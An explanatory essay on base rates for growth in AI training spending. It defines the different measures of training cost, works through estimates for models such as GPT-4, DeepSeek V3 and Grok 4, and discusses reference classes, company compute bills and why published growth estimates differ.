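# Base rates for large increases in AI training spending, and why they are hard to establish

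## Base rates, reference classes and the cost of a training run

Developers train an AI model by running a very large computation that adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The largest training runs have quickly become expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that training Google's translation system GNMT cost about $200,000 in 2016 and that training xAI's Grok 4 cost about $500 million in 2025. Many forecasts of AI progress depend on how far and how fast this spending will keep rising, because money buys computation, and models trained with more computation have generally been more capable.

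Forecasters have disagreed widely about the cost of the most expensive training run. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, gave a median of $35 million for the most expensive run by the end of 2024. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had forecast $1 billion for 2025. Hadshar compares the two forecasts in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra's is nearly thirty times higher, for a date one year later. Testing either forecast against history first requires a few definitions, beginning with what the spending covers.

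### What a training run is

A training run is one continuous computation that sets a model's parameters. Developers carry out many runs to make a product, including small experiments and failed attempts, and the final run produces the released model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the total computation used to develop a model is 1.2 to 4 times the computation in its final run. Most published cost figures cover only the final run.

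Most of the cost of that run is hardware. Cottier and colleagues studied 41 frontier models, defined as models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. On average, 44% of the cost went on the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, 29% on the rest of the servers, 17% on the network that links the servers and 9% on energy. The hardware shares are amortized, so they count only the part of the purchase price that the run uses up, since the developer still owns working machines afterwards. These percentages exclude staff. For four models that the researchers examined in more detail, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, pay and equity for researchers and engineers made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost. None of these figures include the cost of buying training data or the data-centre building.

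### From dollars to computation

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Spending and computation are tied together by an identity:

FLOP = dollars × FLOP per dollar

The developer chooses the first term on the right. The second depends on chip makers, prices and how well the developer's engineers keep the chips busy. Epoch AI's estimates for four well-known models, with costs in 2023 dollars, show the effects of both.

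| Model | Released | FLOP | Cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI multiplied its spending by 20, and each dollar came to buy about 3.4 times as much. The product is 68, which is the growth in computation. Spread over the 2.8 years between the two releases, that is about 2.9x a year in spending, 1.55x a year in what a dollar buys and 4.5x a year in computation. (The costs are rounded to one significant figure, so these rates are rough.)

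Gemini 1.0 Ultra took more than twice as much computation to train as GPT-4 but cost less. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Cottier and colleagues note that these cost Google less than chips from an outside supplier would. So two developers can pay very different prices per FLOP in the same year, and the most expensive model may not be the one that used the most computation.

The yearly growth factor of computation is the growth factor of spending times the growth factor of FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, puts growth in training costs at 3.5x a year and growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49x a year. Their product is 5.2x, close to the dashboard's separate estimate of 5x for the computation behind frontier language models. The match is partly luck, because the chip figure starts in 2023 and the computation figure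 in 2020.

Another reason for caution about the match is that Epoch AI calculated the chip figure by dividing each chip's peak speed on its specification sheet by the price of the chip or its module. A real training run also requires spending on servers and networking, and its chips never reach peak speed. The chip figure also has a wide 90% interval, from 1.36x to 1.66x a year. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market.

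Training time complicates the identity as well. Epoch AI has split the growth in training computation since 2018 into faster chips (1.41x a year), more chips (1.69x) and longer runs (1.53x). A developer who runs the same machines for twice as long gets twice the FLOP. The amortized cost also roughly doubles, so FLOP per dollar stays about the same. But if cost means the purchase price of the machines, it doesn't change, and FLOP per dollar doubles. The identity holds either way, provided both terms define cost the same way.

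Confusing growth in computation with growth in spending leads to large forecasting errors. Computation growing at 5x a year multiplies by 3,125 in five years, while spending growing at 3.5x a year multiplies by about 525. A forecaster who applied the computation rate to spending would predict a budget about six times too large. Cotra's model of when developers could afford to train transformative AI (AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) treats computation and spending separately for this reason. According to Epoch AI's summary, it has separate forecasts for the price of computation, developers' willingness to spend and algorithmic progress, which lowers the number of FLOP needed for a given result.

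### Three ways to state a growth rate

Some authors give growth as a factor per year, some as a doubling time and some in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If *g* is the yearly growth factor, then

OOM per year = log₁₀ *g*

doubling time in years = log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ *g* = 0.301 ÷ (OOM per year)

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4x a year since 2016. The base-10 logarithm of 2.4 is 0.38, so spending rises by 0.38 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. A doubling is 0.301 OOM, so it takes 0.301 ÷ 0.38 = 0.79 years, or about 9.5 months. A tenfold rise takes 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6 years. A doubling time of *T* years corresponds to an annual growth factor of 2 to the power 1/*T*, so spending that doubles every two years grows 1.41x a year.

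| Growth factor per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | Multiple after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 0.11 | 2.6 years | 3.7 |
| 1.49x | 0.17 | 1.7 years | 7.3 |
| 2.4x | 0.38 | 9.5 months | 80 |
| 3.5x | 0.54 | 6.6 months | 525 |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 3,125 |

Orders of magnitude (OOMs) are handy because they add where factors multiply. Spending growth of 0.54 OOM a year and 0.17 OOM a year from cheaper chips add up to 0.71 OOM a year for computation. Percentages are easy to misstate, since growth of 2.4x a year is an increase of 140%, not 240%.

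Cottier and colleagues put a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x around their annual growth estimate of 2.4x. Compounding widens that range to between 32x and 205x over five years, as the last column of the table shows.

### Two kinds of base rate

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Eaton Vance, an investment firm, gives the example of a company with $5 billion in sales that expects to grow 10% a year for five years. The reference class is companies that were once about that size, and the base rate is the share of them that grew that fast.

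A forecaster could calculate the same kind of frequency for training runs by asking how often the top budget rises at least tenfold in five years. Epoch AI's list of large models allows a rough count. The record training cost on the list was $200,000 at the end of 2016, $600,000 in 2017 and 2018, $4 million from 2019 to 2021, $5 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023, $50 million in 2024 and $500 million in 2025. These figures cover five five-year windows. The record rose at least tenfold in four of them and about eightfold in the other, 2017 to 2022.

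The same figures also give a rate of growth, which is the other kind of base rate. The record rose 2,500-fold in nine years, or about 2.4x a year.

The two kinds of base rate measure different things and have different weaknesses. "Four in five" is already a probability, which is what a forecaster wants, but it rests on very little data. Each five-year window shares four years with the next, and without overlap, nine years fit only one complete window and most of a second. Raising the threshold from a tenfold to a fiftyfold increase also cuts the count from four windows to two.

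The growth rate uses the size of every increase and needs no threshold, but it is not a probability. A budget growing at a steady 2.4x a year would rise more than tenfold in every five-year window, since a tenfold rise takes only 1.58x a year. But actual growth came in jumps, so one window fell short. To turn a growth rate into a probability, a forecaster has to know how much growth varies around its average.

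Company revenues show the threshold problem more clearly. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* lists seven US companies in the past fifty years that went from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within about a decade. Turning that count into a base rate requires dividing it by the number of companies that reached $10 billion. Nvidia took eight years to cross the range, but nearly all of its growth came in two years near the end, when revenue slightly more than doubled each year from about $28 billion. If the range started at $28 billion instead of $10 billion, Nvidia's growth would look much faster.

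### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many reference classes, and these have different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and have usually treated it as a difficulty for frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class of cases. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief, either face a version of the same problem or avoid it only by being too uninformative to guide reasoning.

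Hájek divided the reference class problem into a metaphysical part and an epistemological part. The metaphysical part is the question of what an event's probability really is, if it changes with how the event is classified. He held that this question disappears once one accepts that probability is always relative to a condition. A tenfold rise has one probability given that the case is a frontier language model and another given that it is a corporate investment project, and there is no further fact about which is the real one. Hájek conceded that the epistemological part remains, because someone who has to act or place a bet still needs to know which of those conditional probabilities to use.

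The choice of reference class greatly changes forecasts of training budgets. If the most expensive run costs $500 million today and costs grow at 2.4x a year, the rate for the 41 frontier models that Cottier and colleagues studied, the most expensive run in five years will cost $40 billion. Excluding the models that Google trained on its own chips, whose costs are harder to estimate, raises the rate to about 3x and the forecast to about $120 billion. At the 3.5x on Epoch AI's dashboard, the forecast is roughly $260 billion. If a training budget cannot outgrow the revenue of the company paying for it for long, the seven fast-growing US companies look like a relevant class. Their median growth was 1.3x a year, which leads to a forecast of under $2 billion.

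The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. A narrower class is more like the case at hand, but each added requirement removes cases and makes the statistics less reliable. Only a handful of companies have ever trained a model at the frontier, so a narrow class contains few cases, and outsiders have had to estimate most of the costs.

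Forecasters still start from base rates, mainly because the alternative is to start from a story about why this case is special, and such stories are easy to find. A base rate is also a first estimate that other people can check. If two forecasters disagree, they can find out whether they chose different classes, measured different years or interpreted later evidence differently. Eaton Vance recommends starting with the base rate and adjusting it in proportion to new evidence, a habit it associates with superforecasters. Morgan Stanley applied this method to OpenAI's own projection of its revenue growth and found the growth highly improbable by historical standards, but added that nothing in past results makes it unachievable. Given that history, a careful person should want more evidence before believing the projection.

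The data behind a base rate may also be out of date, especially in a field that moves this fast. Hadshar found that some XPT participants had used old data to build their base rates for the price of computing hardware, and so forecast future prices higher than buyers were already paying.

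## What counts as training spending

A base rate for training budgets requires past cost figures that all measure the same thing, and published figures often don't. People use "training cost" for at least five different quantities. The table applies them to GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022.

| Quantity | What it covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rental cost | Hours of chip time in the final run, at a cloud company's hourly price | about $80 million |
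| Amortized cost | The value that the hardware loses during the final run, plus energy | $40 million |
| Purchase price | The whole cluster of chips, servers and network | $800 million |
| Development cost | Amortized hardware and energy for the experiments and the final run, plus research staff | $140–190 million |
| Compute bill | Everything a company pays for computing in a year, including serving its users | none (it belongs to a company, not a model) |

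Cottier and colleagues estimated the amortized cost and the purchase price. The other two GPT-4 figures are rough calculations from their results. They found that rental costs were about twice amortized costs on average, so an amortized cost of $40 million implies a rental cost of about $80 million. They also estimated that the amortized hardware for GPT-4's whole development cost $90 million. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of development cost in the four models they examined most closely, so GPT-4's total development cost should be between $140 million and $190 million.

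The hardware used to train GPT-4 had a purchase price of $800 million, twenty times the model's amortized training cost of $40 million. Amortized cost is more useful for studying the economics of training and selling models over several years, while the purchase price is a better guide to how much capital a newcomer must raise and put at risk. Comparing GPT-4's purchase price with Epoch AI's amortized estimate of $500 million for Grok 4 would suggest that spending fell by more than a third in two years, when amortized cost rose more than twelvefold.

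### Estimating an amortized cost

Cottier and colleagues started from a database of 796 notable models and kept the 276 that had an estimate of training computation and a publication date between October 2015 and the end of 2023. They drew their 41 frontier models from this group. They left out fine-tuned versions of models already on the list to avoid counting the same computation twice.

For each model they needed chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Developers often publish neither number. In that case one can work backwards from the training computation:

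chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second that each chip achieves × 3,600)

The next step is to estimate the cost of a chip together with its share of the servers and the network. Nvidia's A100, a chip that many developers used in the early 2020s, sold for about $15,000 in 2020. Nvidia's prices for complete servers imply that adding the chip's share of the server multiplies this by 1.66, to $24,900. The network that joins the servers accounts for about 19% of a cluster's price, so the researchers then multiplied by 1.23 (1 ÷ 0.81), for a total of about $30,600 per chip.

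Google's TPUs need a different method because Google doesn't sell them. Cottier and colleagues estimated what each version cost to manufacture and what a chip of equal performance would have sold for, then took the geometric mean of the two. For the fourth version, the estimates were $2,203 and $12,119, which is partly why the TPU figures are so uncertain.

Hardware loses value as better chips appear. The researchers assumed a loss of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate at which chips' performance per dollar had been improving. A chip is then worth 72% of its purchase price after one year. For an A100 that had been available for a year when training began, the starting value is about $22,000. The amortized hardware cost of a run is approximately

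starting value per chip × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.14 × ln 10

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32. In this example each chip-hour costs 82 cents. A 90-day run would use up about 8% of the chip's starting value, or 6% of its purchase price. That is the main reason why GPT-4's purchase price is so much higher than its amortized cost.

The last item is energy, which costs the electricity price times the chip-hours, the hardware's rated power and the average fraction of that power it draws, plus an allowance for cooling and power distribution. The researchers used an average draw of 75% for Nvidia's chips and an allowance of 10% for the largest data-centre operators. If each chip, with its share of the server, is rated at 0.8 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, energy adds about 5 cents an hour. This brings the A100's total cost to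 87 cents an hour.

Renting costs more because the price also covers the cloud company's building, staff and profit. BLOOM, an open model from an international group of researchers, took 1.16 million A100-hours to train. Cottier and colleagues estimated its rental cost at $1.99 million, or $1.71 an hour, about twice the 87 cents above. They used the listed price for a three-year commitment because large customers usually negotiate discounts.

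BLOOM is also one of only two models whose estimated cost could be checked against a reported one. The whole project had a €3 million grant, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that the run cost about $1.2 million. That falls between the amortized estimate of $0.8–0.9 million and the rental estimate. The other model was OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to reproduce GPT-3. Judging by its training log, it cost $1.98 million to train, compared with estimates of $1.5 million for renting and $0.7 million for amortized hardware and energy. The amortized estimates were too low for both models, but two old models are weak evidence.

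For models trained on Nvidia's chips, the researchers' 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimated amortized cost. For GPT-4, estimated at $40 million, that is $12 million to $160 million. The interval for purchase prices is narrower, from half to double the estimate, because calculating them doesn't require estimating chip-hours.

### Adding experiments and staff

Development cost requires two further estimates, one of which is for experiments. Cottier and colleagues based theirs on the few projects with usable records. OPT-175B's developers put their total at roughly twice the cost of the largest run, and BLOOM's developers spent about 63% of their computation on smaller models. From such cases, Cottier and colleagues estimated that total development computation is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2.

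To estimate staff costs, they counted the contributors each developer listed, then estimated each contributor's pay and the share of working time spent on the model. GPT-4 had 284 contributors. The researchers assumed a median of 20% of full-time hours for most models and median pay of $330,000 a year, including equity.

In the resulting totals for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, hardware accounted for 47% to 64%, staff for 29% to 49% and energy for 2% to 6%. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier summary of the work, gave 67% as the top of the hardware range. Energy's share is smaller than its 9% average for final runs partly because these totals include staff. Without equity, the staff share falls to between 19% and 33%.

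These shares are a weak basis for estimating the development cost of a newer model because they come from four models and the staff estimates depend heavily on how much each listed contributor worked on the project. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, partly because Google listed 941 contributors and partly because it used its own chips, which made the hardware cheap.

### Why different costs can grow at the same rate

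The growth rate of 2.4x a year since 2016 is for amortized cost. Cottier and colleagues found that rental cost (90% interval 2.1x to 3.1x) and purchase price (2.1x to 3.0x) have each grown 2.5x a year. The three rates are very close, even though purchase prices are ten to a hundred times amortized costs.

If rental cost is always *k* times amortized cost, then

log(rental cost) = log *k* + log(amortized cost)

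On a logarithmic chart the two costs form parallel lines. The factor *k* sets the distance between them but doesn't affect their slope, which is the growth rate. Rental cost grows faster only if *k* rises. Growth of 2.5x against 2.4x would mean that *k* rose about 4% a year, a difference too small for the researchers to distinguish from chance. The depreciation rate has little effect on growth for much the same reason. When the researchers lowered it from 0.14 to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, costs fell by 15% on average but the growth rate barely changed.

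The purchase price is less straightforward, because the fraction of a cluster's value that a run uses up depends on how long the run lasts. The researchers used an estimate that training times had grown 1.2x a year, which implies that purchase prices grew about 2x a year (2.4 ÷ 1.2). Their direct estimate was 2.5x, and they attributed the difference to slight differences in which models each sample included. Some of the close agreement between the growth rates is therefore luck.

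A forecaster who only needs a growth rate can use any of the three definitions, as long as the whole series uses the same one. For predicting when spending will cross a threshold, the level matters as much as the growth rate. Starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, amortized cost growing at 2.4x a year reaches $1 billion around the end of 2026. Rental cost, starting at $80 million and growing at 2.5x a year, reaches it around the end of 2025. The purchase price was already close to $1 billion, so it crosses in mid-2023. The predicted date of "the first billion-dollar training run" therefore varies by more than three years depending on the definition, even if forecasters agree on the trend.

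### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported a training cost of $5.576 million in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining, in which the model learns from a large body of text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Another 119,000 went on extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 on post-training, which shapes how it responds to users. DeepSeek said the total excludes earlier research and experiments.

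The number of hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict that a model like V3 would take about 2.5 million hours. But it predicted a cost of only $2.9 million, because it assumed a price of about $1.16 an hour. Two calculations can therefore give nearly the same number of hours but costs that differ by a factor of two.

*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares V3's $5.6 million with $50–100 million for GPT-4 and concludes that V3 was much more cost-efficient. It's unclear which definition of cost the GPT-4 range follows, though the rental cost of about $80 million would fit. Even if the definitions match, most of the gap exists because V3 used less computation. Its training took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the general formulas, roughly a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek's achievement was to train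 a strong model with that amount of computation, rather than to buy computation at an unusually low price.

V3's other costs are higher. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 chips, which would cost $63 million at the $30,600 calculated above for an A100. The H800 is newer, so the real price was probably higher. If V3's experiments used as much computing relative to its final run as those for the models Cottier and colleagues studied, computing for the whole project would cost $7 million to $22 million, not counting staff. DeepSeek also used one of its R1 reasoning models to improve V3 during post-training, and the $5.576 million presumably leaves out the cost of creating that model.

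### Cases that the definitions leave open

If a developer trains a large model and decides not to release it, the cost is part of the company's compute bill but does not appear on a list of released models. The highest training cost on such a list is therefore only a lower bound on the most anyone has spent on a run. Data on training computation is also missing for about half of the models Epoch AI counts as notable, including many of the newest leading ones, as Our World in Data noted in December 2026.

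Developers also build several products on one base model. In its estimates for OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training used between 1% and 30% as much computation as training their base models. If a base model costs $100 million and a developer makes three later models from it, each with $10 million of extra training, the developer has spent $130 million. Adding up the full cost of all four models gives $430 million, because it counts the base four times. A company's total should count the base once, but $110 million is a reasonable figure for the cost of having one of the later models at all.

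The cost of shared research is harder to divide, since an experiment may help several models or none. One approach is to assign costs by date. Epoch AI's analysis of whether GPT-5 had paid for itself compared the model's profits with all of OpenAI's research and development costs in the four months before launch. That total includes experiments aimed at later models and leaves out older work that GPT-5 relied on.

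Each FLOP costs more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and the developer adjusts its parameters according to how good they are. Generating text keeps a chip's arithmetic units less busy than pretraining does. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, though its appendix gives an even lower range for reinforcement learning. At $2 an hour on an H800, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2.2 million at 25% of peak speed and $5.6 million at 10%. A developer that moves computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning can therefore spend more while using fewer FLOP.

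This stage should count as part of the final run, since it sets the parameters of the model that the developer releases. Denain and Wu include it. Including it barely changes the total for V3, because all post-training took only 0.2% of the hours. For reasoning models, leaving it out could omit a large part of the cost.

Finally, a developer can spread one run over several sites. Rental and amortized cost are still straightforward, because chip-hours can be added across sites. The purchase price must include every site and the links between them, so counting only the largest data centre would understate it. Outsiders may not know which sites were used. For GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, Epoch AI drew on satellite images and other evidence about a Microsoft site in Arizona. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the three low values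 gives $130 million, and the high values $1.2 billion. If OpenAI also used chips elsewhere, an estimate based on that one site would omit them.

### What AI companies pay for computing

Companies' compute spending became much better known in 2026 because Anthropic published its accounts before a planned public share sale. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, November 2026) puts the growth in Anthropic's spending at about 4x a year and OpenAI's at about 3x. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or close to $40 billion a year.

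OpenAI's bill is larger over the same years. Epoch AI noted reports that it would exceed $15 billion in 2025, about three times the 2024 figure, and later put OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion.

A company's computing bill can rise because it uses more computing or because it pays higher prices, and Anthropic's rose for both reasons. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of the company's $9.9 billion bill in the third quarter went on short-term contracts, which Anthropic says cost significantly more than its long-term ones. If the premium were 50%, the same computing on long-term contracts would have cost $8.2 billion. Computing took 58% of revenue, up from 48% a quarter earlier, which implies a second-quarter bill of about $5.6 billion. The bill therefore rose nearly 80% in three months, which is far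 above the long-run pace and a poor basis for extrapolation.

The bill also differs from the purchase price of the machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that cloud companies own nearly all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion upfront and $0.9 billion a year to operate. When a developer rents such a site, another company pays the $38 billion, and the expense reaches the developer's accounts gradually. In the $63 billion deal that Dina describes, banks and an investment firm will fund a new company that buys Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic.

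Commitments also cause confusion because they cover payments that may be due many years from now. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is more than twenty times its current annual bill.

### Why the bill and the largest run can diverge

OpenAI's spending in 2024 shows how little of a compute bill may go to final runs. The figures come from documents investors received that September, so they are partly projections. They included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running models for users) and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years", so Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion as incurred in 2024. On that assumption, the bill was $6.8 billion, of which about $5 billion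 went on research and development.

Only about $480 million of that $5 billion paid for the final runs of models that OpenAI released, including GPT-4.5. This is 9.6% of the computing budget for research and development and 7% of the whole bill. The rest of the $5 billion went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that it never released.

| OpenAI's compute spending, 2024 | Amount | Share of bill |
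|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments and other research and development | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent similar proportions on final runs. Using documents the companies published when they went public, Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's computing budget for research and development and 12.3% of Z.ai's. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated cost for final runs comes from a single video model whose training computation the company did not disclose. Still, all three companies, despite their very different sizes, spent most of the money on something other than final runs.

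These shares imply a much larger multiplier than the 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues used. At OpenAI, computing for research and development cost about ten times as much as the final runs. Part of the difference arises because Cottier and colleagues were estimating the compute for experiments behind one model, while a company's budget also covers failed projects and research for future models. The projects they had records for were also older, and developers may now experiment more. Their multiplier also applies to FLOP, while the company figures are in dollars. Chips often sit idle between experiments, so a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final training.

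The relation between the bill and the largest run is

cost of the largest run = compute bill × share of the bill that goes to that run

and so the growth factor of the run is the growth factor of the bill times the growth factor of the share. Suppose a company's bill grows 3x a year for three years, 27-fold in all, while the share going to its largest run falls by half. The run's cost then rises 13.5-fold, or 2.4x a year. Nothing about the run has slowed relative to its own past trend, but a forecaster who used the bill would predict a cost twice as high.

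The share can fall for several reasons. Serving more customers increases spending on inference, regardless of how much is spent on training. A company may also release more models, or decide that another round of experiments is more useful than a longer final run. OpenAI seems to have made such a choice in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, even as OpenAI's computing budget for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

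Spending on final runs can also grow faster than the total bill. A company that spends 7% of its bill on final runs could raise that spending several times over without paying more in total, by cutting back on experiments or on serving users. Because the share cannot exceed 100%, final runs that start at 7% can outgrow the bill by a factor of about 14 at most. To convert growth in bills into growth in training runs, outsiders need to know how the split is changing, but they have detailed estimates for only a few companies and years. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began to address this by making the allocation of computing one of three measures that it reports to the public.

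## Which years to measure growth over

Estimates of how fast AI training has grown range from 1.6x to more than 11x a year. Some are for computation and others for cost, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the gap comes from which years each study covered and which models it included.

### Estimates from 2018 to 2026

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reports the fastest growth, with the computation used in the largest training runs doubling every 3.4 months since 2012 (3.5 months in the original post, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*). The series began with AlexNet, an image classifier that researchers at the University of Toronto trained on two graphics cards in under a week. It ended in 2017 with DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. By OpenAI's estimate, AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much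 computation as AlexNet. OpenAI found 15 systems that were well known, used a lot of computation for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. A later addendum gives a doubling time of about two years for 1959 to 2012.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 notable systems going back to 1952. Training computation doubled every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022, but only every 9.9 months among a group of "large-scale" models that starts with an early version of AlphaGo in late 2015. The researchers chose these models by eye and then set a matching threshold of 0.76 standard deviations above the average computation for the time, on a logarithmic scale.

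Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) converted estimates like these into dollars. Its main method divided each model's FLOP by the FLOP a dollar bought when the model came out, assuming that chips' performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. Across all 124 systems in the sample, training cost rose 0.51 OOM a year, or 3.2x. For 25 large-scale systems, it rose 0.2 OOM a year, or 1.6x.

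The data in all three studies end in 2022 or earlier. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* extended the computation series to May 2024, and the most recent figure for cost growth is the 3.5x a year on Epoch AI's dashboard.

| Source | Years | Models | Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012–2017 | 15 large systems | Computation | 11.5x | 3.4 months |
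| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2022 | 98 notable systems | Computation | 4.4x | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2015–2022 | 16 large-scale systems | Computation | 2.3x | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 2009–2022 | 124 notable systems | Cost | 3.2x | 7.1 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 2015–2022 | 25 large-scale systems | Cost | 1.6x | 18 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2018–2024 | Ten largest at each date | Computation | 4.2x | 5.8 months |
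| Epoch AI, 2026 | To 2026 | Frontier models | Cost | 3.5x | 6.6 months |

In its 2023 study, Epoch AI estimated that chips' performance per dollar improved by 0.12 OOM a year. Subtracting that from OpenAI's figure still leaves cost growing nearly 9x a year, more than five times the rate for large-scale systems.

Some forecasters did extend OpenAI's trend. In 2022 Lohn and Musser of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, calculated from it that the largest run of 2021 would have cost $450 million. On Epoch AI's current list, the most expensive run of that year has a cost of $4 million.

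### Why the estimates differ

Only four of the 15 systems in OpenAI's sample date from before 2014, and one of them, a game-playing system called DQN, used about 1/200 as much computation as AlexNet. In a small sample, the points at either end strongly affect the slope of the fitted line. Here the early points were very low and the last ones very high, which made the line steeper.

More data from the same years would not have changed OpenAI's result much. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to 31 systems from the period OpenAI studied and got a doubling time of 3.7 months. The doubling time rose to 4.5 months when they left out the seven large-scale systems, and to 5.7 months when they kept those systems and extended the sample to February 2022.

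In their results for that longer period, computation doubled every 3.7 months up to December 2017 and every 4.5 months afterwards, but every 5.7 months over the whole period. Overall growth can be slower than growth in either half only because the fitted line drops about twentyfold between them, from 10²¹ FLOP at the end of the first half to 5 × 10¹⁹ at the start of the second. The first half ends with DeepMind's very large Go systems, which pull the line up, and the second begins with more ordinary models.

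AlphaGo Zero is the most extreme of these outliers. In Epoch AI's 2023 study, it cost about 5,000 times as much as the trend line predicted for its date. PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, cost twice as much as AlphaGo Zero but only about 50 times as much as the trend line predicted. A high outlier makes growth look faster if it comes near the end of a period and slower if it comes near the start. AlphaGo Zero came at the end of OpenAI's series but early in the large-scale series that ran from 2015 to 2022, so it helped to make the first estimate very high and the second very low.

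Moving the start date can have the same effect as removing outliers. In the 2023 study, training costs across all systems grew 2.8x a year from September 2015, but 3.8x a year from late October 2017, after the last AlphaGo system. Starting about two years later therefore raises a seven-year projection more than eightfold. When Epoch AI left the two largest AlphaGo systems out of its 2024 analysis, its estimate of recent growth in frontier computation rose from 3.3x to 4.2x a year.

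The size of this outlier is in doubt. Epoch AI's current list of models puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, hundreds of times less than the earlier estimates. That is about 1,400 times as much as AlexNet, which implies a doubling time of 5.8 months rather than 3.4. But another system on the same list also supports the fast growth OpenAI found. GNMT, from September 2016, used 14,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, which implies a doubling every 3.5 months over four years.

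Much of this early growth came from a change in who paid. According to OpenAI, most results before 2014 used between one and eight graphics chips, which a university group could afford. By 2016 the large projects used up to a hundred. Companies then began to fund much larger flagship projects, and Sevilla and colleagues cite a rough cost estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero. They found that large-scale models started about a hundred times above the existing trend.

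A move from research budgets to company budgets happens once, but an average growth rate spreads the resulting jump in spending over every year measured. Suppose spending doubles every year for six years and also jumps a hundredfold once, when companies take over. Spending rises 6,400-fold in all, or 4.3x a year. A forecaster who extrapolates 4.3x for another six years is predicting a second hundredfold jump on top of the yearly doubling.

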